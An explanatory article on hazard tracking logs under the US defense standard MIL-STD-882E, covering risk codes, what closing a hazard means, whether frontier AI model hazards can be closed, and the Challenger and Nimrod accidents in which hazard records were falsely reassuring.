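# Hazard tracking logs and whether frontier AI hazards can be closed

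## Hazards, risk and the tracking log

A hazard tracking log records the conditions in a system that could kill or injure people or destroy property, what engineers have done about each one, and who accepted the remaining risk. It is also called a hazard log or a hazard tracking system. In American defense work, the governing document is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers weapons, vehicles, infrastructure and software from first design to disposal, and it binds contractors whose contracts require it.

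Hazard tracking methods were developed for machines whose parts people had designed. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, keep discovering what their models can do after releasing them. Whether anyone can close the hazards of such a model in a log is an open question, and stating it precisely requires a few terms.

### Hazard, causal factor and mishap

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unintended event or series of events that causes death, injury, damage or loss. The Department of Defense also counts occupational illness and environmental harm. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard.

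If a pressurized hose of flammable hydraulic fluid runs beside a hot exhaust duct in an aircraft, that arrangement is the hazard, even when nothing goes wrong. A bracket that slowly rubs through the hose is a causal factor, and the resulting fire in the engine bay is the mishap. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk, presents these terms as a chain and adds a last link, the effect, which here would be burns to the crew and the loss of the aircraft.

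The distinction between a hazard and its causal factors matters when someone proposes a repair. Switching to a fluid that cannot burn removes the hazard, while a better bracket removes only one causal factor, because hoses also leak for other reasons.

### Severity, probability and the risk code

Risk, under the standard, combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen. Severity has four categories, and meeting any one criterion is enough to put a mishap in a category:

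| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more working days | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
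| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Category 1 is the highest on the scale, so it includes both a mishap that kills one mechanic and one that kills ten thousand people. A program may use its own categories if it derives them from the standard tables and the relevant part of the Department formally approves them.

Probability has six levels. The main text describes them in words and gives a figure only for Improbable, generally less than one in a million. Appendix A, which is guidance and binds nobody, offers example bands for all but the last:

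| Level | Meaning for a single item | Example band |
|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to happen often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
| B, Probable | Will happen several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C, Occasional | Likely to happen sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D, Remote | Unlikely but possible | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may never happen | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
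| F, Eliminated | Cannot happen | None |

These bands differ in width. Remote covers three powers of ten, so a mishap with a chance of 1 in 2,000 gets the same letter as one with a chance of 1 in 900,000. Unlike the other five levels, Level F means that the hazard is gone. Instructions, warnings and protective clothing can never justify assigning it.

A risk assessment code joins the two grades. Code 1A means a Catastrophic mishap that is Frequent, and 3C means a Marginal one that is Occasional. A matrix then turns each code into a risk level:

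| | 1, Catastrophic | 2, Critical | 3, Marginal | 4, Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

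Short of elimination, then, a hazard that could kill someone never drops below Medium, however rare the mishap.

The probability figures are meaningful only with a unit of exposure. Appendix A defines a frequency as the number of mishaps divided by a specified amount of use, such as flight hours, missile firings, miles driven, years of service or the life of one item. Suppose the hydraulic fire has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per flight hour. In the example bands, that is Remote, code 1D, a Serious risk. Over an airframe's life of 8,000 hours, the chance is about 8 percent, which is Probable, code 1B, a High risk. A fleet of 200 such aircraft would be expected to have 16 fires, and the code becomes 1A. Because the code changes even though the engineering is identical, a program has to write down every numerical definition of probability it uses. The appendix adds that it should also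 state the size of the fleet.

The Department of Defense treats software separately because, in its view, nobody can estimate the failure probability of a software function from historical data, as engineers do for a pump or a valve. Analysts instead grade software by how much control it has. The grades range from software that commands potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention to software with no bearing on safety. The grade and the severity category together determine how much work the team must do. For the most critical software, the team must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. If the team doesn't do this work, the log shows the software's contribution as a High risk, and the program manager must either fund the work or ask someone to accept the risk.

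### The eight elements of the process

The log is part of an eight-element process. Teams usually carry out the elements in order, though they may have to go back and repeat some.

1. **Document the approach.** The program manager, who is the government official responsible for the system, and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which requirements apply and how the proper authority will accept risks. They also set up the log.
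2. **Identify hazards.** Analysts work through the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. They draw on accident data and on experience with similar systems.
3. **Assess risk.** They give each hazard a severity category and a probability level across all the system's modes, such as operation, maintenance and storage. The first assessment becomes a fixed baseline.
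4. **Identify mitigations.** A mitigation is a measure that eliminates a hazard or lowers the severity or probability of its mishap. Engineers look first for a design that removes the hazard, then for a design change that reduces the risk, then for engineered devices, then for warning devices, and last for signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards they should avoid relying on that last group alone.
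5. **Reduce risk.** The team chooses among the candidates by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and puts its choices into the system.
6. **Verify and validate.** Verification shows that the team implemented a mitigation, and validation shows that the mitigation works. The evidence may come from analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
7. **Accept the risk.** Before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard, an authority designated in Department instructions must accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk. If that risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must formally concur first.
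8. **Manage risk over the life cycle.** After the system enters service, the program office keeps the log up to date as users, missions, hardware and software change. A new hazard, or an old one that proves worse than anyone thought, needs a fresh acceptance.

Following the order of preference in the fourth element, engineers working on the hydraulic hose would first consider a fluid that does not burn, then a safer route for the hose, then an automatic shutoff valve, then a fire detector in the cockpit, and only then an instruction to mechanics to inspect the hose every hundred hours.

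### What the log contains

Section 4 of the standard sets the minimum data for the log and applies whenever a contract invokes the standard. Task 106 sets a longer list that applies only if the contract names it. The table shows both lists, with invented entries for the hydraulic hose.

| Field | Source of the requirement | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Section 4 and Task 106 | Flammable fluid under pressure beside exhaust duct |
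| System, subsystem and mode | Task 106 | Transport aircraft; hydraulics; flight |
| Applicability | Task 106 | Airframes built to the third issue of the drawings |
| Requirements references | Task 106 | Fire-protection clause of the specification |
| Causal factor | Task 106 | Bracket wears through hose |
| Mishap | Section 4 and Task 106 | Fire in engine bay |
| Effects | Task 106 | Death of crew, loss of aircraft |
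| Initial, target and event risk | Section 4 and Task 106 | 1B at first; 1D as the goal; 1C for flight tests (all per aircraft life) |
| Mitigations, identified and selected | Section 4 and Task 106 | Five candidates; shutoff valve and detector selected |
| Verification | Section 4 (of the risk reduction); Task 106 (the method) | Valve test on a ground rig |
| Hazard status | Section 4 and Task 106 | Open |
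| Person and office responsible for action | Task 106 | Lead hydraulics engineer, contractor |
| Risk acceptance | Section 4; Task 106 adds the authority's title and organization, the date and the location of the signed document | None yet |
| Hazard management log | Task 106 | Dated list of every change to the record |

Task 106 also provides for data on hazardous materials. In the table, target risk is the level that the program manager plans to reach. Event risk applies to one specified configuration (an exact version of the hardware and software) during one event, such as a flight test or the system's entry into service. Applicability identifies the hardware designs or software releases that the whole record covers, so that a reader can tell whether it still describes their machine.

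The standard does not list permitted values for the hazard status field. The Department of Defense requires the tracking system to be "closed-loop", but the conditions for closing a single record are a separate question.

### Where the standard stands

MIL-STD-882 dates to July 1969, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue. Revision D, published in 2000, removed much of the detail. Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, wrote that it specified what contractors had to achieve and let them decide how. Government and industry asked for the task descriptions back, and revision E restored them in May 2012. It also added the Eliminated level and the techniques for software.

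Change 1 followed on September 27, 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, told a defense industry conference that its purpose was to add the protection of civilians during military operations. She describes a new definition of civilian harm, related requirements and some editorial corrections, but mentions no change on autonomy or AI. The 2012 text has a category for autonomous software, but it concerns how much control the software has and applies equally to conventional programs. In October 2023, Green, speaking for himself, said the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning.

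Officials had seen the gap earlier. In January 2021 the Air Force's materiel command drafted a revision F. In the cover letter, which Green quotes, the command called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" and objected that software safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The draft added machine learning to the software safety process, but the matrix for grading the criticality of AI functions remained unfinished.

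A joint working group then spent 2022 looking for an outside standard that might replace the military one. It found 31 candidates and judged only one worth a full evaluation. According to Hales, the group rejected that one in December 2022, partly because its criteria for hazard tracking were thin and it did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. By October 2024 the group had counted 62 gaps in revision E, as DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). Revision F was to follow only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, with a revision G after that. In June 2026 GlobalSpec still listed Change 1 as the current version. Anyone applying the standard to an AI model therefore has to work from a text written for other purposes.

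### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a command to another program. Developers train the model rather than writing its behavior line by line. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, and then train it further on example answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results. They learn what it can do largely by trying it. Mitigations for such a model are usually called safeguards, and developers use several at once. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests. Filters, often smaller models, screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. Monitoring checks for signs of misuse across many conversations,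 and access limits restrict the riskiest functions to users the developer has vetted. In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack the model to find out what gets past the safeguards. Releasing a model means letting outsiders use it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still change the filters or withdraw access after release, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because anyone can then run and alter a copy.

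Nothing stops a developer from opening a hazard log for a model of this kind. Which of the log's steps can the developer complete?

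## What it takes to close a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E does not define a closed hazard. Its 49 defined terms include initial risk, target risk, event risk and acceptable risk, but not closure, and the word "closed" appears only in "closed-loop", which is also undefined. In ordinary engineering usage, a closed loop returns the result of a process to its starting point. The phrase therefore probably means that someone must follow every hazard in the log until there is an outcome to record, but the standard does not specify which outcomes count.

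The optional tasks do not settle what closing a hazard requires. Under Tasks 102 and 103, which cover safety plans, the contractor must describe its tracking system in detail, and under Task 106 the government can add data elements. A program can therefore write a closure rule into its plan or contract, but two programs can comply with the standard and still mean different things when they mark a hazard closed.

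Change 1, issued in 2023, does not seem to have filled the gap. Hales lists no changes to tracking or verification, and the only one she lists that concerns acceptance is that the standard now cites the whole 5000 series of Department instructions instead of just one of them.

Under MIL-STD-882E, once safety engineers have assessed a software function as having no bearing on safety, nobody has to analyze or verify it for safety again. The standard has no equivalent rule for hazards.

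### Four meanings of "closed"

Someone who calls a hazard closed may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Where the standard covers it | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The hazard is no longer present | Probability level F, in 4.3.3 | A design change that brings the hazard back |
| Verified control | The hazard remains, but its mitigations are in place and evidence shows that they work | 4.3.6 | Wear, a changed part, a new environment, contrary data |
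| Accepted risk | A designated authority has signed for a stated risk in a stated configuration | 4.3.7 | A new configuration or event, or a revised risk |
| Administrative closing | Someone has entered "closed" in the status field | A required field, with no rule for filling it in | A new entry |

Any of these can hold without the others, as the hydraulic hose beside the hot exhaust duct shows.

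Suppose a designer switches the aircraft to a fluid that cannot burn because it is easier to buy, and doesn't tell the safety team. The fire hazard has been eliminated. The log still shows it as open, nobody has checked which fluid the factory uses, and nobody has signed anything. (Nobody needs to sign for the fire, because the risk matrix gives "Eliminated" in place of a risk level and there is no risk left to accept.)

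Now suppose the flammable fluid stays and the team installs an automatic shutoff valve. The valve passes every test and the results are in the log, so the control is verified. The aircraft still may not fly with a crew until the authority signs, because the standard requires the authority to accept the remaining risk before people are exposed to it.

An authority can also accept the risk without a valve, perhaps so that a prototype can complete a short series of flights. The standard allows something similar when the safety analysis of critical software is unfinished. Signing the acceptance does not physically change the aircraft, and people disagree about whether it is enough to close the hazard.

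Closing a record for administrative reasons takes even less. An employee tidying the database at the end of a contract could mark every remaining record closed. Someone else could merge two records by closing one and fail to copy a causal factor into the other. The Department of Defense sets no permitted values for the status field, so neither entry breaks a rule about that field. If a program's contract includes Task 106, the program must keep a history of changes to each record, so a careful reader could find the edit. But a reader who sees only "closed" could miss a hazard that still exists until an accident exposes it.

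In the broadest sense, closing a hazard means deciding that its record needs no further action. An entry of just "closed" leaves out the reasons for that decision. A later engineer could check a more specific entry, such as "eliminated by change of fluid" or "control verified, risk accepted at 1D for the third issue of the drawings."

### Level F and what cannot earn it

Under clause 4.3.3, training, warnings and protective equipment cannot justify assigning a hazard level F. The clause does not mention engineered devices, which might suggest that a good enough shutoff valve could justify it.

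The rest of the standard suggests that a valve does not justify level F. That level is for hazards that are no longer present, and the order of preference for mitigations places devices after elimination, for use only when designers cannot feasibly eliminate the hazard. A fire could still start, and the valve would only interrupt it. Even if the valve failed only once in a billion leaks, the hazard would be level E (Improbable) with code 1E, a Medium risk that someone must still accept.

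Moving a hazard from E to F requires an argument from the design, such as that the fluid does not burn at the temperature of the duct. More testing can justify moving from C to D, or from D to E, because tests put an upper limit on a probability. That limit is never zero, so tests cannot justify an F by themselves.

Whether a hazard can be eliminated also depends on how broadly the analyst words it. If the analyst records "flammable fluid under pressure beside exhaust duct", switching to a nonflammable fluid eliminates the hazard. If the analyst records "pressurized line beside exhaust duct", the line can still burst and spray hot fluid over a mechanic after the switch, so the hazard can't be assigned level F until someone moves the line. Narrow wording makes elimination easier to claim but requires more records to cover the same machine.

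A probability level of F (eliminated) applies only to the design that was assessed. Years later, a purchasing office might propose a cheaper, flammable fluid. If the contract includes Task 304, the contractor reviews each proposed engineering change for new hazards and for effects on existing ones, and somebody should notice the fire hazard during that review. The safety assessment report under Task 301 must include eliminated hazards as well as remaining ones, so the reason for choosing the original fluid is still on file.

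Eliminating one hazard can create another. A nonflammable fluid, for example, may irritate the skin or damage the seals. Tasks 204 and 205 require the contractor to check that its mitigations have not introduced new hazards, and each new hazard needs its own record.

The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. Taken literally, that would require every hazard to reach level F (eliminated). The discipline of system safety aims only for acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost, and most of the process deals with hazards that remain in the system.

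### Verifying the control

Clause 4.3.6 requires both verification and validation for every mitigation the program has selected.

Whether a mitigation is installed and whether it works are separate questions. An inspector may find a shutoff valve in every aircraft, but the valve may close too slowly to starve a fire. Or the valve may work on the test rig but be missing from the 30 aircraft that left the factory before the drawings changed.

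The clause asks for "appropriate" methods and doesn't define the word. It sets no number of trials, confidence level or pass mark. Several optional tasks add some structure:

- Task 303 has the contractor help decide which mitigations each test will check and recommend criteria for judging them. After the test, it assesses how well they worked as tested and looks for new hazards.
- Task 401 requires the contractor to consider deliberately causing or simulating failures, and to specify tests wherever analysis or inspection cannot show whether a mitigation is adequate.
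- Task 105 has the contractor join a working group that tries to reach agreement on how effective the mitigations are and how far they have reduced the risk.

Task 401 also covers safety tests that are not feasible. For example, a contractor can't set fire to a crewed aircraft in flight to test whether the crew survives. In such cases the contractor recommends other evidence, such as engineering analysis, analogy with similar equipment, laboratory tests, mockups or simulation. An infeasible test therefore doesn't automatically prevent verification, but the team then has the harder job of deciding what probability level the indirect evidence supports.

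For software, Appendix B says that a team should assess insufficient evidence as risk, so it should not presume that an inadequately tested function is safe. The appendix is not mandatory, but this guidance is consistent with the mandatory rule for unfinished software analysis.

### Accepting the risk

Clause 4.3.7 requires the risk from a hazard to be accepted before exposure to it begins. Exposure can begin more than once, because tests, demonstrations and entry into service are separate events. According to a note in the clause, one system may need several risk assessments and acceptances over its life.

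The authority accepts the risk of a particular configuration of the system. The program must give the government a record of that configuration and the documents that supported the decision, and the government keeps them for as long as the system exists. An investigator can then establish which valve and which software the decision covered, even twenty years later.

Serious and High risks require the concurrence of the users' representative, who must be at a level equivalent to the authority's. When a system enters service, the representative comes from a command or agency that the Department has designated to represent the users. For a test, the representative comes from the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk.

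The standard sets no ceiling on what an authority may accept. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without more mitigation. Two authorities could look at the same hose, valve and test results and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Because acceptability depends on the authority's decision, an engineer cannot establish it by measuring the aircraft.

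### Tracking after acceptance

An accepted hazard stays in the log, which clause 4.3.8 requires the program office to maintain until the system is disposed of. The contractor's role may end much sooner. Under Tasks 102 and 103, it hands over its tracking data when the contract closes out, even though the hazards are still present in the aircraft.

The office has to consider mishap data and data on the system's condition, as well as changes to the system and its use. It must also have procedures to ensure that the people who manage risk learn of those changes, for instance by giving them a role in the process that approves new configurations. If a serious mishap occurs, the office gives the investigators an analysis of the hazards that contributed to it.

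Two clauses cover risks that turn out to differ from the assessment, in slightly different terms. Under 4.3.7, the authority must accept the revised risk if data from service show that a known risk is higher or lower than previously recognized. Under 4.3.8, a new hazard or a higher risk level (one of four grades from Low to High) triggers the requirement.

The difference between 4.3.7 and 4.3.8 can matter when a hazard's code changes but its risk level does not. Suppose a hazard is rated 2E, a Critical mishap that is Improbable, and new data show that the mishap could kill someone. The code becomes 1E, but both codes are Medium, so 4.3.8 does not clearly require a new signature. Under 4.3.7 the risk is higher, and somebody has to accept it again. The safer reading is that 4.3.7, the broader clause, governs, because both clauses are mandatory and satisfying 4.3.7 also satisfies 4.3.8.

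Neither clause waits for a mishap. User feedback or experience with a similar system is enough to make an old acceptance out of date.

### Earlier revisions and a commercial standard

Logs and textbooks from before 2012 use different terms. Revision C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), called its tracking task "Hazard Tracking and Risk Resolution", a title that implies an end point. Revision E calls the corresponding task "Hazard Tracking System". Revision C's stated aim was to eliminate hazards or reduce their risk to a level acceptable to the "managing activity". This was usually the government office buying the system, but it could be a contractor that imposed safety tasks on its own suppliers. Under revision E, the Department's instructions determine who may accept a risk.

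Revision C also defined hazard probability as the combined probability of the events that create the hazard, whereas revision E uses the probability of the mishap. For the hose, the first is the chance that flammable fluid ends up near a hot duct, and the second is the chance that a fire breaks out. An engineer who copies a probability level from a 1993 record into a current log may therefore be entering the probability of the hazard instead of the mishap.

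Revision D, from 2000, used the term "residual mishap risk." Revision E defines initial, target and event risk, but has no defined term for the risk that remains after mitigation. The event risk at entry into service is what people usually mean by "residual risk."

The conditions for closing a hazard are weaker in SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010, Revision A, than in MIL-STD-882E. The Pentagon's working group rejected this commercial standard as a replacement in 2022. A replacement had to meet all ten of the group's essential elements, which included criteria and data elements for hazard tracking and a formal requirement for risk acceptance. According to Hales, the SAE standard has a similar step-by-step method, but it has no mandatory risk matrix, gives too little information about who may accept a risk, and is not written in language that binds a contractor. Its tracking criteria are also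 thin, and it does not require approval of a risk before exposure. A developer could therefore follow the method, choose its own matrix and close a record without anyone outside the company having agreed to the risk.

### One hazard from entry to reopening

This example follows the invented record for the hydraulic hose through a complete cycle. All probabilities are per aircraft life of 8,000 flight hours. In this example, a fire starts only if the hose leaks onto the duct and the shutoff valve fails to close.

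| Stage | Evidence | Chance of fire | Code and risk level | Status entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Record of similar aircraft, no valve | About 8 percent | 1B, High | Open |
| Target | Valve must fail no more than about once in 80 leaks | Below 1 in 1,000 | 1D, Serious | Open, mitigation selected |
| Flight tests | Prototype valve fails once in 20 | 1 in 250 | 1C, High | Open, risk accepted for flight tests only |
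| Entry into service | Production valve fails at most once in 200 | 1 in 2,500 | 1D, Serious | Closed: control verified, risk accepted |
| Field report, third year | 6 of 150 valves found stuck | About 1 in 310 | 1C, High | Reopened |
| New valve | Fails at most once in 200, including in salt air | 1 in 2,500 | 1D, Serious | Closed for modified aircraft, open for the rest |

When it logs the hazard, the team considers a nonflammable fluid and a new hose route. It rejects the fluid, which would ruin seals throughout the hydraulic system, and the route, for which there is no space. It chooses the valve and adds a fire detector as a backup, which it leaves out of the calculation. The hazard can no longer be eliminated, so the best code the record can reach is 1E.

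The prototype valve is unreliable, but the program wants to begin flight tests. The authority for High risks accepts the 1C risk for these tests after the command responsible for the test crews concurs. The acceptance covers the prototype configuration and expires when the tests end.

Before the aircraft enters service, inspectors confirm that every airframe has the production valve. Engineers simulate 600 leaks on a ground rig, and the valve closes every time. If its true failure rate were 1 in 200 or worse, the chance of 600 successes in a row would be at most 5 percent. The team therefore takes 1 in 200 as a cautious figure and assigns 1D. That is a Serious risk, so the users' representative must again concur before the authority signs. After someone enters the status, the record meets three of the four meanings of closed, although the hazard still exists.

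Three years later, mechanics at a coastal base find valves that salt corrosion has stuck open or shut. There has been no fire. Across the fleet, 6 of 150 valves are stuck open, a failure rate of 1 in 25. This makes the chance of a fire over an aircraft's life about eight times what the authority accepted, and raises the expected number of fires in the fleet of 200 from 0.08 to 0.64. The rig tests were sound for the conditions they covered, but they did not expose the valves to salt air.

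The program office changes the code to 1C and reopens the record. Because the risk level has risen from Serious to High, the old signature no longer covers aircraft that keep flying. The office can ground them or ask the authority for High risks to accept 1C while engineers work on a repair. It might also order mechanics to cycle the valves every 25 hours. That would help in the meantime, but the program should avoid relying on a procedure alone for a Catastrophic hazard.

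A new valve made of a different alloy then goes through the whole sequence: a review of the proposed change, 600 more simulated leaks (this time with salt spray), inspection of the modified aircraft and a new acceptance of the risk at 1D. Replacing the valves takes two years, during which the record has to show 1D for aircraft built or modified to the fourth issue of the drawings and 1C for those still on the third, so a single "closed" status would be wrong for part of the fleet.

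## Two accidents in which the hazard record was wrong

Official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found that the hazard records were falsely reassuring. Engineers had designed both machines and could take them apart, so errors like these can occur in any hazard log and do not depend on the peculiarities of AI.

### Challenger: the criticality rating

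Each shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside, with putty packed in front of them. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. On January 28, 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the joint's history through NASA's files.

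NASA graded components by the consequences of their failure. Criticality 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R meant that this could happen only if a backup failed too. On November 24, 1980, NASA listed the joint as 1R, which implied that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one failed.

The text of that entry contradicted the grade. Pressure in the motor bent the joint open, and NASA did not know whether the secondary ring would still seal above about 40 percent of the maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, told the Commission that, based on this wording, he would grade the joint a 1.

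Marshall changed the grade to 1 on December 17, 1982, after further tests. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on March 28, 1983. The next shuttle took off on April 4. Aldrich and a colleague said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied it.

Several managers continued to believe the backup would work unless the parts of a joint fitted together unusually badly. The Commission discovered that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the accident.

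### How erosion became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches in one of the field joints, which connect the booster's segments. It was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, but Marshall did not enter it in the tracking system.

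Marshall began tracking the erosion only after a flight in February 1984 damaged another field joint. In March, engineers wrote in the new record that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and that a ring with a simulated 0.095 inches of erosion had held pressure in the laboratory. They concluded that the problem was not a constraint on future launches. The margin was only about 5 percent, and the 0.090 figure assumed that the primary ring had sealed before the gas attacked it.

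That assumption failed on the flight of April 29, 1985. On June 25, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the left booster and found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed. Gas had passed it and eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. The maximum erosion forecast for nozzle joints at a February review had been 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary.

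### The launch constraint and its waivers

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, and the center's problem assessment committee imposed a launch constraint in response in July 1985. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint applied until someone had established a measure to prevent the problem from recurring or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly.

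Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He said a constraint required him to present the latest damage at the flight readiness review, the series of meetings that cleared a shuttle for launch, and show that the damage was within previous experience. Five of the six flights came back with signs of hot gas at a nozzle joint.

NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle program office in Houston about any launch constraint, but Marshall did not do so. Jesse Moore, who headed the final review, did not know about either the constraint or the waivers, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported from the Commission's findings.

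Marshall did not put a similar constraint on the field joints, one of which later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, the field joint analysis was suspect too. He replied that the pre-launch leak check, in which technicians pumped air into each joint, explained the nozzle damage. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so the remedy was to test at 200, as NASA already did on the field joints.

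The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. After NASA raised the nozzle test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds, the share of flights with ring damage at those joints rose from 12 to 56 percent. At 200 pounds it reached 88 percent. The leak check could find a ring that had failed to seal, but it probably made erosion more common.

### The request to close

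By December 1985, some of the erosion records had been open for well over six months. Brian Russell, a manager at Thiokol, testified that Kingsbury, Marshall's director of engineering, reportedly wanted such old problems closed. Kingsbury had written in September that the seals needed priority attention.

On December 6, Russell sent his colleague Al McDonald a memorandum giving 17 reasons to close the erosion problems. The reasons included test results, plans for future tests and the work of a Thiokol task force that was still developing a new seal. McDonald forwarded the request to Lawrence Wear at Marshall on December 10. He wrote that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time, and he enclosed the plan for resolving it.

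Russell told the Commission that engineers normally closed a problem only after they had put a correction in place and verified it. When the chairman asked why he had proposed closing this one while Thiokol was still looking for a fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

Marshall's tracking staff entered "contractor closure received" on December 18. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, they entered "problem is considered closed". Mulloy and Wear testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request and that both entries were mistakes.

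The mistake still affected the launch review. A quality representative normally told the reviewers which problems were open in the system, so they could check that someone had dealt with each one. Before Challenger's flight, the representative did not raise the O-ring problem because the system showed it as closed, although it had been closed only administratively. The shuttle therefore took off with no waiver on file and no visible constraint.

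### Nimrod XV230: open entries and a finished safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He called the fire "a pure technical failure". The arrangement was much like the invented example of the hydraulic hose beside the exhaust duct.

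Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), also examined the aircraft's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, British defense projects use the hazard log to keep safety information consistent and decisions traceable.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analyzed the Nimrod's hazards for the Ministry between 2001 and 2004. It left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At least one hazard had both labels, so the shares overlap and between 40 and 70 percent of the hazards were unfinished.

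Hazard H73 had both labels. It covered a catastrophic fire at the hot-air ducts, including the cross-feed duct that ignited the fuel on XV230. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had not properly assessed this hazard.

The labels were accurate, since the work on H73 was incomplete. But the Ministry had a completed safety case by 2005, and the aircraft kept flying. In Haddon-Cave's view, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the Nimrod Review's finding that the officer who signed off the safety case had failed to check it carefully.

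According to Army Technology, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the Ministry's Nimrod project team, told the inquest that the possibility of an explosion in the compartment containing the pipe had been graded "improbable". He said it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action. A BBC report, which a user copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004. Baber's account is compatible with the "Unclassified" label if the team had recorded a provisional probability without finishing the classification.

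Little evidence supported the word "improbable". Haddon-Cave noted in his report (*XV230 Chapter 13*) that nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analyzed past failures of the ducts. This kind of fire needs leaking fuel and an exposed hot surface in the same place, so estimating its probability requires knowing how often each occurs.

### Four ways to close a hazard falsely

The two histories contain four distinct errors, not all of which involved marking a hazard "closed". An organization can also treat a hazard as settled while the log still shows it as open.

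| Error | Challenger | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|
| Closing on past success | NASA accepted erosion because earlier flights had survived it | The people compiling the safety case relied on 30 years of successful flying |
| Closing on a planned fix | Thiokol cited future tests and a task force as reasons for closure | No clear example |
| Treating unfinished entries as safe | Mulloy waived an open constraint six times | The aircraft flew with H73 "Open" and "Unclassified" |
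| Rating probability without evidence | NASA credited a backup seal that it could not verify under pressure | The project team called an explosion "improbable" without leak trends or a study of duct failures |

Past success is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare and the number of trials is small. Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th. Even if the first 24 flights had been identical, their success would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of failure was no more than about 12 percent per flight. They were not identical, and the rings' condition was getting worse. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each successful flight encouraged NASA to lower its standards for the next.

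A planned fix can be a good reason to keep a program going, but it doesn't reduce the risk to anyone who flies before the fix is in place. McDonald's letter is an unusually clear example because in it he both asked Marshall to close the records and said the work was unfinished.

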